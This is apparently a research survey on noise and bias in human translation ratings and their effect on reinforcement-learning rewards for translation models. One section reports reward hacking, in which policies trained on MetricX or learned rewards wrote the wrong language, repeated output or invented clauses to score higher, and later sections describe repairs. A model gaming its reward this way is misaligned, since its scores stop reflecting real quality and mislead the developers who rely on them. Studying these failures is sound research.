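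Raters who revise existing annotations may trust them too much. To test this, Riley and colleagues planted false major errors. Raters left 12.8% of them unchanged in Chinese-to-English and 24.8% in English-to-German, and one rater left 78.8%. Such deference could inflate agreement, so the researchers compared revised annotations from entirely separate raters. With revision, agreement on which of two translations was better, or that they were equal, rose from 53% to about 57% in Chinese-to-English and from 57% to 65% in English-to-German.

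Low agreement is common in other languages too. For *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), Almaghout, Federmann and Gao at Apple collected two sets of professional MQM annotations for web texts in 70 language pairs. Alpha between the human scores was below 0.667 for nearly every pair, and lowest on average for pairs without English. The researchers note that 0.667 may be an unrealistic standard for such a subjective task.

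Human raters agreed unusually closely on translations into Egyptian Arabic in WMT's 2025 competition, where their ESA scores reached alphas above 0.90. About 60% of these translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the instructions required a score of zero for any translation in the wrong variety. This rule determined the score for most of the translations, and the zeros also widened the spread of scores, which raises alpha.

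### How the task changes the judgement

An earlier experiment in Kreutzer's thesis shows that raters' answers also depend on the task. Ten native German speakers, most of them students of translation or interpreting, judged English-to-German translations of TED talks. They marked the wrong words in 100 sentences and corrected another 100. For each sentence, Kreutzer calculated the share of words an annotator had marked or changed.

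| | Marking | Correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Words judged wrong | 12.5% | 26.1% |
| Sentences left untouched | 26.2% | 0.3% |
| Alpha, same annotator twice | 0.522 | 0.820 |
| Alpha, different annotators | 0.201 | 0.542 |

Annotators marked errors in some translations and rewrote others. Automatic scores showed no drastic difference in quality between the two sets, so annotators seem to have applied a stricter standard when they could rewrite the text. Kreutzer found that they often changed translations that were already adequate and fluent. Marking, by contrast, could miss errors, because annotators could not mark a word that was missing.

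The alphas for correcting were calculated only from the share of words each annotator changed, so two annotators who changed different words could count as agreeing. The higher alphas therefore do not show that corrections were more accurate. Annotators also lacked information they needed. One left the translation of "I am a nomadic artist" as *Ich bin ein nomadischer Künstler*, which is masculine, while the reference used the feminine *Künstlerin*. The English sentence does not show the speaker's gender, so every rater in a group could accept *Künstler* and be wrong.

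Noisy judgements were still useful for training. Kreutzer fine-tuned the translation model separately on corrections and on markings, and its BLEU score rose from 23.9 to 24.6 in both cases, even though annotators had agreed much less about the markings. Correcting a sentence also took about five times as long as marking it.

### The ceiling that noise sets

Noise in human ratings limits how well any reward model can appear to perform. Suppose the scores of two raters correlate at 0.48. Assume that the raters are equally reliable and that their errors are independent of each other and of true quality. The correlation between them, $\rho$, is then the share of the variance in one rater's scores that comes from true quality. A perfect predictor would output $\mu$ exactly, and its correlation with one rater's scores $s$ would be

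$$\operatorname{corr}(\mu,s)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)\operatorname{Var}(s)}}=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)}{\operatorname{Var}(s)}}=\sqrt{\rho}$$

With $\rho=0.48$, even a reward model that made no mistakes could reach a correlation of only about 0.69 ($\sqrt{\rho}$) with a single rater. A model that scored 0.55 against a single rater would have a correlation of about 0.79 with true quality, since $0.55/\sqrt{0.48}\approx0.79$.

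Averaging the scores of $n$ raters divides the variance of their errors by $n$ and raises the ceiling to

$$\sqrt{\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

Four raters give a ceiling of about 0.89. Reaching 0.99 would take 54 raters for every translation.

Real raters often violate both assumptions. If one rater is more careful, the ceiling is higher for that rater and lower for the other. If raters tend to overlook the same errors, their scores correlate more strongly than their accuracy alone would produce. In that case, 0.69 is still the ceiling for predicting a rater, but a model reaches it by reproducing their shared mistakes. A model trained on one person's scores could exceed the ceiling for that person by learning their habits.

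### Better raters, more raters and what an average hides

Some of this noise comes from poor measurement, and there is good evidence that expertise, training and better task design reduce it, though not that they remove it. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found that professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did. Zouhar and colleagues gave raters a tutorial and fuller descriptions of each score range, and the average gap between two raters fell from 15.9 points to 13.4. In their larger trial, showing three translations at once instead of one cut the gap from 20.0 to 17.0.

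Joint training can produce much closer agreement. In *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026), a study of English–Chinese simultaneous interpreting, two raters practised on shared examples and agreed on how to classify errors. Their intraclass correlation, a measure similar to alpha, was 0.970 for error counts and 0.926 for language quality. But the test covered only five outputs, so the 95% confidence interval for language quality ran from 0.270 to 0.992. Joint training also works by teaching raters a common standard, which may not be the one a particular client would choose.

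The time raters spend also makes a large difference. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) recruited 13 professional translators to judge English-to-Russian translations without a time limit. The translators spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each segment, compared with 34 seconds in WMT's original ESA evaluation, and found 4.66 errors per segment instead of 0.65. Their overall scores divided eight sets of translations into seven statistically distinct groups, while the original scores divided them into only two. A quick evaluation would have missed most of these errors even if it had averaged scores from many raters.

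The experiment does not show how closely the experts agreed, because only one of them judged each segment. Popov and colleagues tested agreement in a less specialised group, whose members judged the same segments as one another. Averaging three raters' scores made the results more stable, but the words that two raters marked as errors overlapped by only 59%.

The experts also scored accuracy and fluency separately. The human translation came third for accuracy, with 80.8 against 83.7 for the best system, but first for fluency, with 87.1 against 84.1. Careful rating measured both qualities more precisely, but which one should count for more depends on what the translation is for.

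Averaging scores from more raters reduces random error, and also individual bias, because strict and lenient raters balance out. It does not remove errors that most raters share, and it hides disagreements between raters who imagine different purposes for the translation. Suppose raters judge two French versions of "I am glad that you agree" in a message to a customer, one with *vous* and one with *tu*. Half imagine a formal bank and give the *vous* version 90 and the *tu* version 50. The other half imagine a company with a friendly house style and give the opposite scores, so both versions average 70.

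Both versions average 70. With 400 raters, each average would almost certainly fall within 3 points of 70, yet no rater gave either version a 70. A reward model trained on the averages would score the two versions equally, although either company would find one of them 40 points better. The rating model is wrong here because it gives each translation a single true quality, $\mu_i$, and treats the effect of the imagined company as part of the rater's personal reaction, $d_{ij}$. Researchers could measure this effect by giving a specification to half of the raters, chosen at random, and checking whether they disagree with each other less than the remaining raters do.

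### When a judge agrees with people better than they agree with each other

Automatic judges now often agree with human judgements as closely as human raters do. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) ranked human annotators and automatic metrics by their agreement with human judgements, and the best metrics often ranked level with the annotators or above them. In *TransEvalnia* (2025), scores from the language model Sonnet correlated with human scores about as well as the scores of two groups of human raters correlated with each other.

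Almaghout and colleagues tested four language models as annotators. On MQM scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human annotators significantly better than the humans agreed with each other in 25 of 70 language pairs, and significantly worse in 7. Twenty of those 25 pairs did not include English, and human agreement was lowest in pairs of this kind. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, the two sets of human scores agreed at about chance level or below, while the model agreed much better with one set than with the other, which suggests that one set was faulty. But on ESA scores, the model did significantly better in only 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and domain, and significantly worse in 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

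A judge can pass this test without being very accurate, because a comparison of two raters includes the errors of both, while a comparison of the judge with one rater includes only one rater's errors. If raters correlate with each other at 0.48, then by the ceiling calculation a judge that correlates at 0.75 with true quality would correlate with each rater at about $0.75\times0.69\approx0.52$. The judge would agree with raters better than they agree with each other, yet leave 44% of the variance in true quality unexplained.

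Even a judge that predicted the average rater perfectly would still give an inexact reward, because it would reproduce the errors that raters share and mix the purposes they imagined for the translation in whatever proportions those happened to occur. Almaghout and colleagues therefore warn against treating higher agreement as a reason to replace people.

A language model judge can also make mistakes that human raters do not. In the Egyptian Arabic test, the language models gave high scores to accurate translations in Modern Standard Arabic, although their instructions also said to give such translations zero. Their agreement with the human raters was worse than chance. Using one of these models as the reward would train an Egyptian Arabic system to write Modern Standard Arabic instead, and scoring the same translations again would not reveal the problem.

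## Random noise, systematic error and what training does with each

Random noise in the reward mainly slows learning if its mean is zero. For example, a human rater who overlooks an error today may notice it tomorrow. Systematic error, or bias, changes what the policy learns, and stronger optimisation makes the change larger. A language model judge that gives high scores to the wrong variety of Arabic, for instance, will probably do so again.

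### How each kind of error enters the gradient

REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm for training on a reward, moves the policy's parameters along the gradient, the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest. Without the penalty for moving away from the earlier model, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

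The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes translation $y$ more likely, and the reward sets how far the parameters move in that direction. The algorithm estimates the mean of these updates from a few sampled translations.

Suppose each observed reward is the true reward plus noise $\varepsilon$, which averages zero for every translation. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r+\varepsilon)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid x,y]}_{0}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\bigr]=\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

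The noise leaves the average gradient unchanged but makes each estimate of it less reliable. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, it adds $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2$ to the variance of an estimate from one sample. Averaging over more samples reduces this added variance.

A bias $b(x,y)$ is the same every time a given translation is scored, so it does not average out. The expected gradient becomes the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[r+b]$, so training maximises the sum of quality and bias. The bias alters the result only if it favours some translations of a source over others, because adding the same amount to all their scores doesn't change how they compare.

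Suppose a policy chooses between two translations, each with probability 0.5, and their true rewards are 0.8 and 0.6. Raising the policy's one parameter makes the better translation more likely. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of 0.7 as a baseline, and the gradient is then 0.05 whichever translation the policy samples. Reward noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives each gradient estimate a standard deviation of 0.1, twice the gradient. Averaging 400 samples reduces that to a tenth of the gradient. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles, the same precision takes 1,600 samples.

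If the reward has no noise but overrates the worse translation by 0.3, the gradient is −0.025. Training then makes the worse translation more likely, and more samples only make this outcome more certain.

### How a reward model turns noise into bias

The argument about noise assumes that each translation the policy produces gets a new, independent rating error, as if fresh raters scored every sample. But developers usually fit a reward model to a fixed set of ratings. If raters happened to miss the same kind of translation mistake in several training examples, the reward model may learn to overlook it, turning random noise in the ratings into a fixed error in the reward.

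Fixed errors matter even if they average zero over all translations, because training favours the translations that score highest. Suppose a source has 100 equally good translations, and the reward model's errors on them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The top-scoring translation will be overrated by about 12.5 points on average, or about 16 if there are 1,000 translations.

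Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that *Mending the Holes* uses, can also make small errors count as much as large ones. It samples several translations of each source, subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the translations are equally good, their rewards differ only by error, and the division gives those differences the same overall size whether the errors were 0.1 points or 5.

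### Simulated raters and eBay customers

Researchers first studied imperfect ratings in simulation, where they could control the errors. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) used sentence-level BLEU as the true quality and distorted it to imitate human ratings. "Bandit" means that the system receives a score only for the translation it produced. With undistorted scores, one pass over about 165,000 sentences of TED talks raised average sentence BLEU by 2.82 points for German to English and 1.08 for Chinese to English.

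Coarse ratings did little harm. Rounding scores to six levels did not reduce the gain, and even binary ratings left an improvement of at least a point. To imitate disagreement between raters, Nguyen and colleagues measured how far individual ratings of 7,200 sentences differed from each sentence's average. A translation with an average of 50 out of 100 could easily receive anything from 20 to 80. Noise with a fifth of this variance had no effect on the gain, while the full human variance reduced it by about 30%. Larger amounts reduced it quickly, though the models still improved on their starting point. This fits the theory, since each model had only one pass to average out the noise.

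The simulation also included harsh and lenient raters, who turned a score $s$ between 0 and 1 into $s^\rho$. For most values of $\rho$, at least 90% of the gain remained. At the harshest setting, $\rho=4$, the gain fell by as much as 35%, because a score of 0.3 shrinks to about 0.008 and most translations then look equally bad. But this distortion never ranks a worse translation above a better one, so the experiment did not test the kind of bias that pushes a policy towards bad translations.

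Learning from real customers was harder. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used about 148,000 star ratings for some 70,000 translated eBay product titles. Training on the star ratings brought no significant improvement. Training on implicit feedback from users' behaviour in cross-language product searches improved both translation scores and performance on the search task.

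The same training methods had worked with simulated rewards on product titles, so the star ratings probably caused the failure. Kreutzer attributes the better results from search behaviour to lower noise. Each title had only about two ratings, and there was no way to collect more during training, so averaging could remove little of the noise. However, customers may also have shared a bias, for example by rating the product instead of its translated title, and a failed training run can't distinguish between the two explanations. Search behaviour also measured how well translations served a definite purpose, helping people find products.

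### Eight hundred rated translations

After the eBay result, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler collected a small set of more careful judgements for *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They took 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with one English translation from a general system and one from a system adapted to the talks. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen others chose the better one in each pair or marked no preference. Some items appeared twice to measure consistency. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the two tasks.

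| Judgements | Different raters | Same rater twice |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ratings, adjusted for each rater's mean and spread | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Adjusted ratings, 8 most consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Pairwise choices | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Pairwise choices, 5 most consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Raters found comparing translations slightly easier than rating them. They were also more consistent with themselves when comparing, but with so few raters this difference was not statistically significant. The hardest part of rating was weighing different kinds of error against each other, especially in long sentences with few but serious mistakes. Raters struggled to compare translations that were similar or equally bad.

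The researchers then fitted reward models, using regression for the ratings and the Bradley–Terry model for the choices. Because they had only 800 examples, they added 90,000 translations from other domains, scored with BLEU. Four-fifths of the training batches came from this additional data, so the reward models learned a good deal from BLEU as well as from human judgement.

Kreutzer and colleagues repeated the experiments with "clean" simulated scores to separate the effect of rater noise from that of having little data. The table shows the BLEU scores of the resulting translation systems.

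| Training signal | Clean simulated scores | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| The 800 scores directly, without a reward model | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model fitted to pairwise choices | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward model fitted to ratings | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| A fresh clean score for every new translation | 32.5 | not available |

Human ratings improved the system by 1.1 points, compared with 5.5 points from unlimited clean scores. Most of the shortfall came from having too few scored translations to predict the quality of new ones. With clean scores for the same 800 translations, the reward model reached only 28.2, 0.1 points higher than with human ratings.

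Keeping only the eight most consistent raters raised agreement (alpha) from 0.28 to 0.51, but the final BLEU score stayed at 28.1. Halving the number of raters may have cancelled the benefit, since each average then contained fewer ratings. The comparison also favours the clean scores, because they came from BLEU or a closely related metric and final quality was measured with BLEU. A human evaluation might have ranked the systems differently.

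### Whether the reward matters at all

A year later, Choshen and colleagues questioned whether rewards were responsible for such improvements. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), they replaced the BLEU reward with a constant reward of 1 for every translation, and BLEU scores improved about as much as they had with the BLEU reward.

By the derivation above, a constant reward has an expected gradient of zero. Each sample still changes the policy, because a positive reward makes the sampled translation more likely. Suppose one of two translations has a probability of 0.9. Nine times in ten the policy samples it and makes it slightly more likely, and one time in ten it samples the other and takes a step nine times as large in the opposite direction. These steps cancel on average, but over many steps the policy tends to drift towards one translation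 or the other, concentrating probability on it. Choshen and colleagues called this the peakiness effect and suspected that it explained the gains. They also argued that a policy which mostly samples words that are already probable would rarely find better ones.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the test in two situations. When a model trained on TED talks received further training on the same data, its BLEU score rose from 34.1 to at most 34.7. The model had so little left to learn that a useless reward could look nearly as good as a useful one. The reward made a large difference for a model trained on general text, which had much more to learn about TED talks.

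| Training on TED talks, starting from a general model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4 |
| Constant reward | 20.4 |
| BLEU as reward | 22.6 |
| BLEU minus the average reward | 24.5 |
| BLEU compared across five translations per source | 27.1 |

The constant reward concentrated probability more than any other reward in the experiment, but it brought no improvement. *Revisiting the Weaknesses* (2021), another version of the paper, reports that scores fell with a constant reward at the normal learning rate and rose by only 0.09 points at a tenth of that rate. The results also show that a baseline helps. BLEU is never negative, so without a baseline even a bad translation becomes more likely when the policy samples it. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline makes below-average translations less likely.

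These experiments show that a useful reward matters when the policy has something to learn, and that a rise in BLEU alone doesn't show that the reward caused it. An easy way to check whether it did is to run the training again with a constant reward.

### Ratings against preferences

In the 2018 experiment, the predictions of the reward model fitted to human ratings correlated at −0.22 with an automatic error rate, compared with −0.13 for the model fitted to pairwise choices (more negative is better). In *ReMedy*, Tan and Monz (2025) argue for training on preferences because they consider regression on noisy ratings unreliable. When they trained COMET-22's underlying pretrained language model on preferences, it ranked pairs of translation systems correctly 85.8% of the time, compared with 82.8% for COMET-22, which was trained by regression. Accuracy on individual segments rose from 54.5%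 to 55.4%.

ReMedy's preferences, however, come from ratings. Tan and Monz take two translations of the same source with human scores $h^+$ and $h^-$, treat the higher-scoring translation as the preferred one, and minimise

$$L=-\log\sigma\bigl(r_\psi(x,y^+)-r_\psi(x,y^-)-(h^+-h^-)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a margin, which demands a larger lead in reward when the human scores are further apart. The raters' sense of how much better one translation is therefore stays in the data, whereas the pairwise choices of 2018 recorded only a winner.

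Taking differences also changes the noise. When the same person scored both translations, the rater's general strictness, $b_j$ in the previous section's model, cancels. But the difference contains the random errors of both ratings, so its random error has twice the variance of a single rating's. Preferences built this way help most when raters differ in strictness but are otherwise consistent. They help less with the 2018 ratings, because the researchers had already adjusted those for each rater's mean and spread and averaged them over as many as sixteen people.

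The tests also differed. ReMedy's main results measure how often a metric ranks translations or systems correctly, which is close to what its loss rewards. The 2018 test correlated predictions with error rates across different source sentences. A pairwise loss never compares translations of different sources, so it doesn't directly train the model to score them on a common scale.

Without a fixed scale, ReMedy's rewards climbed to an average of 17. A penalty on scores outside −3 to 3 lowered the average to 1.3 and raised accuracy, averaged over systems and segments, from 65.9% to 72.9%. The 2018 pairwise model had no such penalty and used a much smaller network. Any of these differences might explain the opposite conclusions, but neither study tested them against each other. The results could both hold if ratings are better to collect when data is scarce, and pairwise comparison is a good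 way to train on those ratings when data is plentiful.

ReMedy also did better than XCOMET as a training reward. Tan and Monz used each metric to rank three existing translations of every source, then trained a 13-billion-parameter translation model to favour the better ones. On the 2022 WMT test set, the model reached a BLEU score of 29.8 with ReMedy and 28.6 with XCOMET, and the ReMedy-trained model also scored slightly higher on XCOMET itself. But ranking three finished translations is an easy test of a reward model, because the translation model can't search for new text that the reward model overrates.

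### What policies write when they exploit a metric

Tan and Monz's tests show that some metrics do not reliably rank a correct translation above one in the wrong language, a weakness that other researchers encountered in training. The tests use the ACES challenge set, which pairs correct translations with ones that contain a known type of error. A metric scores 1 if it always ranks the correct translation higher and −1 if it always ranks the incorrect one higher. On wrong-language errors, a 13-billion-parameter version of MetricX scored −0.32, so it usually ranked the incorrect translation higher. ReMedy's largest model scored 0.31 with a reference translation but only 0.04 without one.

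*Mending the Holes* shows how a policy can exploit this weakness. Liu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University trained language models using a reference-free version of MetricX as the reward, with scores from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). The table shows the MetricX scores for four faulty outputs from a model that was supposed to translate an English sentence about gymnastics safety into Chinese.

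| Output | MetricX score |
|---|---|
| A paraphrase in English | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation, then the same translation again | −2.91 |
| A Korean translation | −2.36 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented clause about not having to worry about safety | −2.05 |

Under the MQM weights that MetricX's scale follows, one major error counts for 5 points, so all four outputs scored better than a translation with a single major error. The repeated translation exploits the fact that MetricX can work with or without a reference and receives all its texts joined together, which makes the second copy look like a reference that matches the translation perfectly. A model with half a billion parameters learned to repeat its translation in every case, while the larger models never did.

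LLaMAX, one of the larger models, initially produced 7.67% of its translations in the wrong language. After training on MetricX alone, this rose to 92.43%. Training penalized moving away from the earlier model, but the penalty was weak ($\beta=0.01$) and did not prevent this.

*RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to distinguish GPT-4o's English translations of Chinese subtitles from those of a smaller model, and it did so correctly 99.5% of the time. When the smaller model was trained to increase this reward, the reward kept rising, but the model added material that was not in the source. Its translations ended up worse than those of a model trained by ordinary supervised learning.

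The 99.5% was misleading because it measured how well the reward model could tell two particular translators apart. The reward model could have learned GPT-4o's style, which a policy can imitate without translating more accurately. As the policy changed, it also produced kinds of text that the reward model had never seen.

In *Translation with Thought*, where the reward was a COMET-type score, the policy learned to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source. A reader could spot most of these failures immediately. They earned high rewards because the metrics had learned from the output of normal translation systems, which rarely make errors such as writing Korean when asked for Chinese. A metric's high agreement with people on such data is weak evidence of how it will score text that a policy has found by searching for high rewards.

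### Which repairs worked

All three teams added a second source of information whose errors differ from those of the first. *Mending the Holes* gives a translation the minimum reward of −25 if a language-identification program finds the wrong language. Otherwise, it adds up to 20 points for word alignment, which matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. Unmatched source words suggest omissions, and unmatched words in the translation suggest additions.

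The language check alone reduced LLaMAX's wrong-language output from 92.43% to 3.96%, but the translations were still too long, averaging 79 tokens compared with 62 for the references. Adding word alignment shortened them to 65 tokens. For translations out of seven test languages, it also raised a variant of BLEU from 12.4 to 18.1 but slightly lowered the XCOMET score, from 70.8 to 70.3, so anyone relying on XCOMET alone would have rejected the addition.

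Human raters confirmed that the complete method improved on the original model. They preferred the new translations in 51% of English-to-Kannada cases and found the two equal in 39%. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, the figures were 42% and 34%. But raising the weight on word alignment from 20 to 25 made every automatic score worse, and the team chose 20 by checking translations against references, which many low-resource languages lack.

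Li and colleagues instead retrained the reward model on the policy's latest output, so that it could learn to penalise new ways of gaming the reward. After the first round, GPT-4o's average rating of the subtitles rose from 3.26 to 3.68, compared with 3.46 for supervised learning. After another round, the rating fell to 3.53, even though COMETKiwi's score rose again. GPT-4o also supplied the translations that the policy was learning to match, so its ratings are not independent evidence.

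On news translation, the team had the reward model predict BLEU as well. The table shows English to Chinese after each round of training.

| Round | BLEU, retraining only | COMETKiwi, retraining only | BLEU, with BLEU prediction | COMETKiwi, with BLEU prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 33.3 | 69.6 | 34.8 | 69.1 |
| Second | 31.7 | 70.8 | 38.6 | 69.7 |
| Third | 30.1 | 71.9 | 39.4 | 72.6 |

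With BLEU prediction, both metrics improved, but without it they diverged. The divergence could mean that the policy was exploiting the reward model, or that it was finding good translations worded differently from the reference, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

*Translation with Thought* used the simplest repair, adding BLEU to the COMET reward, and both scores then rose. However, its main quality measure averages BLEU, COMET and COMETKiwi, so two of the three metrics in that measure were also in the reward.

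BLEU is a poor judge of meaning but a useful check on a learned metric, because it gives low scores to output that shares few words with the reference, such as a Korean sentence when the reference is Chinese, or a vague paraphrase of a precise reference. It also penalizes good translations that differ from the reference. Repairs like this depend on someone having noticed the problem, or on new data that reveals it. Lowering the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain could in principle protect against unknown errors, but only if the model is uncertain where its scores are wrong.

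### When an error in the reward does no harm

Some reward errors are harmless and a few are useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses training with policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, and classifies errors by their effect on true quality. An error is harmful if it gives a high reward to a bad output that training then favours. It is benign if it affects outputs that still receive a low reward, or that the initial policy almost never produces, because neither kind of output gains much probability during training.

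A beneficial error gives a low reward to a mediocre output. The paper proves that mediocre outputs can gain probability and stall training for an arbitrarily long time, so underrating them can speed up progress towards good ones.

A calculation with three translations shows how this can happen. Suppose an excellent translation has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has 0.6 and 60%, and a bad one has 0 and 39%. The average reward is 0.37. If the policy has a separate parameter $\theta_y$ for each translation, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\theta_y)$, the gradient for each parameter is the translation's probability times the difference between its reward and the average:

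| Translation | Gradient with accurate rewards | Gradient if the mediocre one scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.0063 | 0.0099 |
| Mediocre | 0.1380 | −0.0060 |
| Bad | −0.1443 | −0.0039 |

With accurate rewards, the mediocre translation's parameter rises about 22 times as fast as the excellent translation's. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the excellent translation at first becomes less likely, despite having the highest reward. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre translation a reward of 0, the excellent translation becomes more likely from the start.

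This is not a reason for developers to welcome errors, since they would need to know which outputs are mediocre and whether the policy can already produce better ones. If the policy couldn't produce an excellent translation, underrating the mediocre one would remove the main reason to prefer it to the bad one. A reward model's average accuracy is a weak guide to its value in training because the same error can be harmless for one policy and ruinous for another. A metric that overrates Korean would hardly matter to a policy that never writes Korean when asked for Chinese, but LLaMAX already used the wrong language in 7.67% of its translations, which gave training plenty of examples to reinforce.

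## Three reasons a quality score can be uncertain

A reward model's prediction of 65 out of 100 for a translation might be far from the score a reader would give because careful readers disagree about the translation, the model learned from too few similar examples, or nobody stated what the translation is for. Each problem needs a different remedy. Asking the client about the audience won't make a metric penalise Korean output when the job was Chinese, and collecting more ratings won't show whether "you" in the source text refers to a friend.

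Statisticians usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric, or data, uncertainty comes from chance, and epistemic, or model, uncertainty comes from ignorance. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates them with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" as they are about the toss, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word. Translation scores are also subject to specification uncertainty, which means not knowing the purpose, audience or standard by which to judge the translation.

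### Exact definitions

Take one source and one translation. Let $S$ be the score from a randomly chosen rater, $z$ the specification and $r$ the reward model's output. Write $\mu_z$ for the mean score under specification $z$, and $\mu$ for the average of these means, weighted by how likely each specification is. The expected squared error of the reward then splits exactly into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(S-r)^2\bigr]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(S\mid z)\bigr]}_{\text{data}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_z(\mu_z)}_{\text{specification}}+\underbrace{(\mu-r)^2}_{\text{model}}$$

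Data uncertainty is the spread in scores that remains when every rater works to the same specification. More training data can help a reward model estimate this spread but doesn't reduce it, because the raters still disagree. Only changing the task can reduce it. For example, if the model predicts the average score of four independent raters instead of one rater's score, the variance falls to a quarter. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, similarly notes that measuring additional features can reduce data uncertainty.

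Specification uncertainty is how much the mean score varies across the specifications the job might have. Stating the purpose and audience removes this uncertainty to the extent that they determine how raters should judge.

Model uncertainty concerns the gap between $r$ and $\mu$. Nobody can observe $\mu$ directly, so in practice model uncertainty is an estimate of how large the gap might be. More relevant training data would reduce this uncertainty.

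*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov et al., 2026) proves this three-way split for all proper scoring rules, which are losses that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting the true probabilities. The paper also matches each part to an action. A system can ask for clarification when specification uncertainty is high, and developers can improve the model when model uncertainty is high. The system can avoid the risk from data uncertainty only by declining to predict.

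### One sentence, two audiences

Suppose "I am glad that you agree" has two French versions, one with *tu* and one with *vous*, and the message might be for a friend or a business partner. Raters who know the audience give the mean scores below, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 10 around each mean.

| Version | Friend | Business partner | Mean at even odds | Variance between contexts | Variance between raters |
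|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *tu* | 90 | 40 | 65 | 625 | 100 |
| *vous* | 50 | 90 | 70 | 400 | 100 |

The law of total variance adds the variance within contexts to the variance between them. For the *tu* version at even odds,

$$\operatorname{Var}(S)=\underbrace{10^2}_{100}+\underbrace{\tfrac12(90-65)^2+\tfrac12(40-65)^2}_{625}=725$$

Specification uncertainty therefore accounts for 86% of the variance. If each rater independently imagines one of the two audiences, the average of $n$ ratings has a variance of $725/n$. Its standard deviation is 2.7 points with 100 raters and 0.27 with 10,000, so the average converges on 65. That score is 25 points too low for a friend and 25 too high for a business partner. A reward model trained on these averages would always score the *vous* version higher, by 70 to 65, even though raters who know that the reader is a friend rate the *tu* version 40 points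 higher.

Reporting the variance along with the mean doesn't fully solve the problem. A single bell curve with a mean of 65 and a variance of 725 peaks at 65 and puts 29% of ratings between 55 and 75. If each audience's ratings follow their own bell curve, the real distribution has peaks near 40 and 90, and only about 7% of ratings fall in that range.

The mean and variance also depend on how likely each audience is. If the message opens with a first name and the reader is 90% likely to be a friend, the mean for the *tu* version rises to 85 and the variance between contexts falls to 225. Raters may imagine the audiences in different proportions than occur in actual use. If 95% of a company's messages go to business partners, the *tu* version's average score should be 42.5, so the 65 that a reward model learned from raters who imagined both audiences equally often is wrong even as an average.

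### Where the familiar causes belong

*Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* (Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues, 2021) lists four sources of uncertainty in translation metrics. It classes noisy human scores and poor or insufficient references as data uncertainty, and complex, non-literal translations and unfamiliar domains as model uncertainty. The table adds another source, an unstated audience, and gives a remedy for each.

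| Cause | Kind of uncertainty | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters disagree despite a shared specification | Data | Nothing within the task as posed |
| Poor or too few references | Data, if the references are fixed | Better references, which change the input |
| Unusual but correct translations | Model | Ratings of similar translations |
| Unfamiliar domain | Model | Ratings from that domain |
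| Unstated audience | Specification | A statement of the audience |

The classification depends on what a metric receives as input. If it receives only one poor reference, it can't recover the missing information, however many examples it was trained on, but a second reference may supply it. Glushkova and colleagues found that their confidence intervals tended to narrow as they added references. But they also averaged the predictions from the different references, which tends to narrow intervals anyway, so the narrowing alone doesn't show that the metric had better information.

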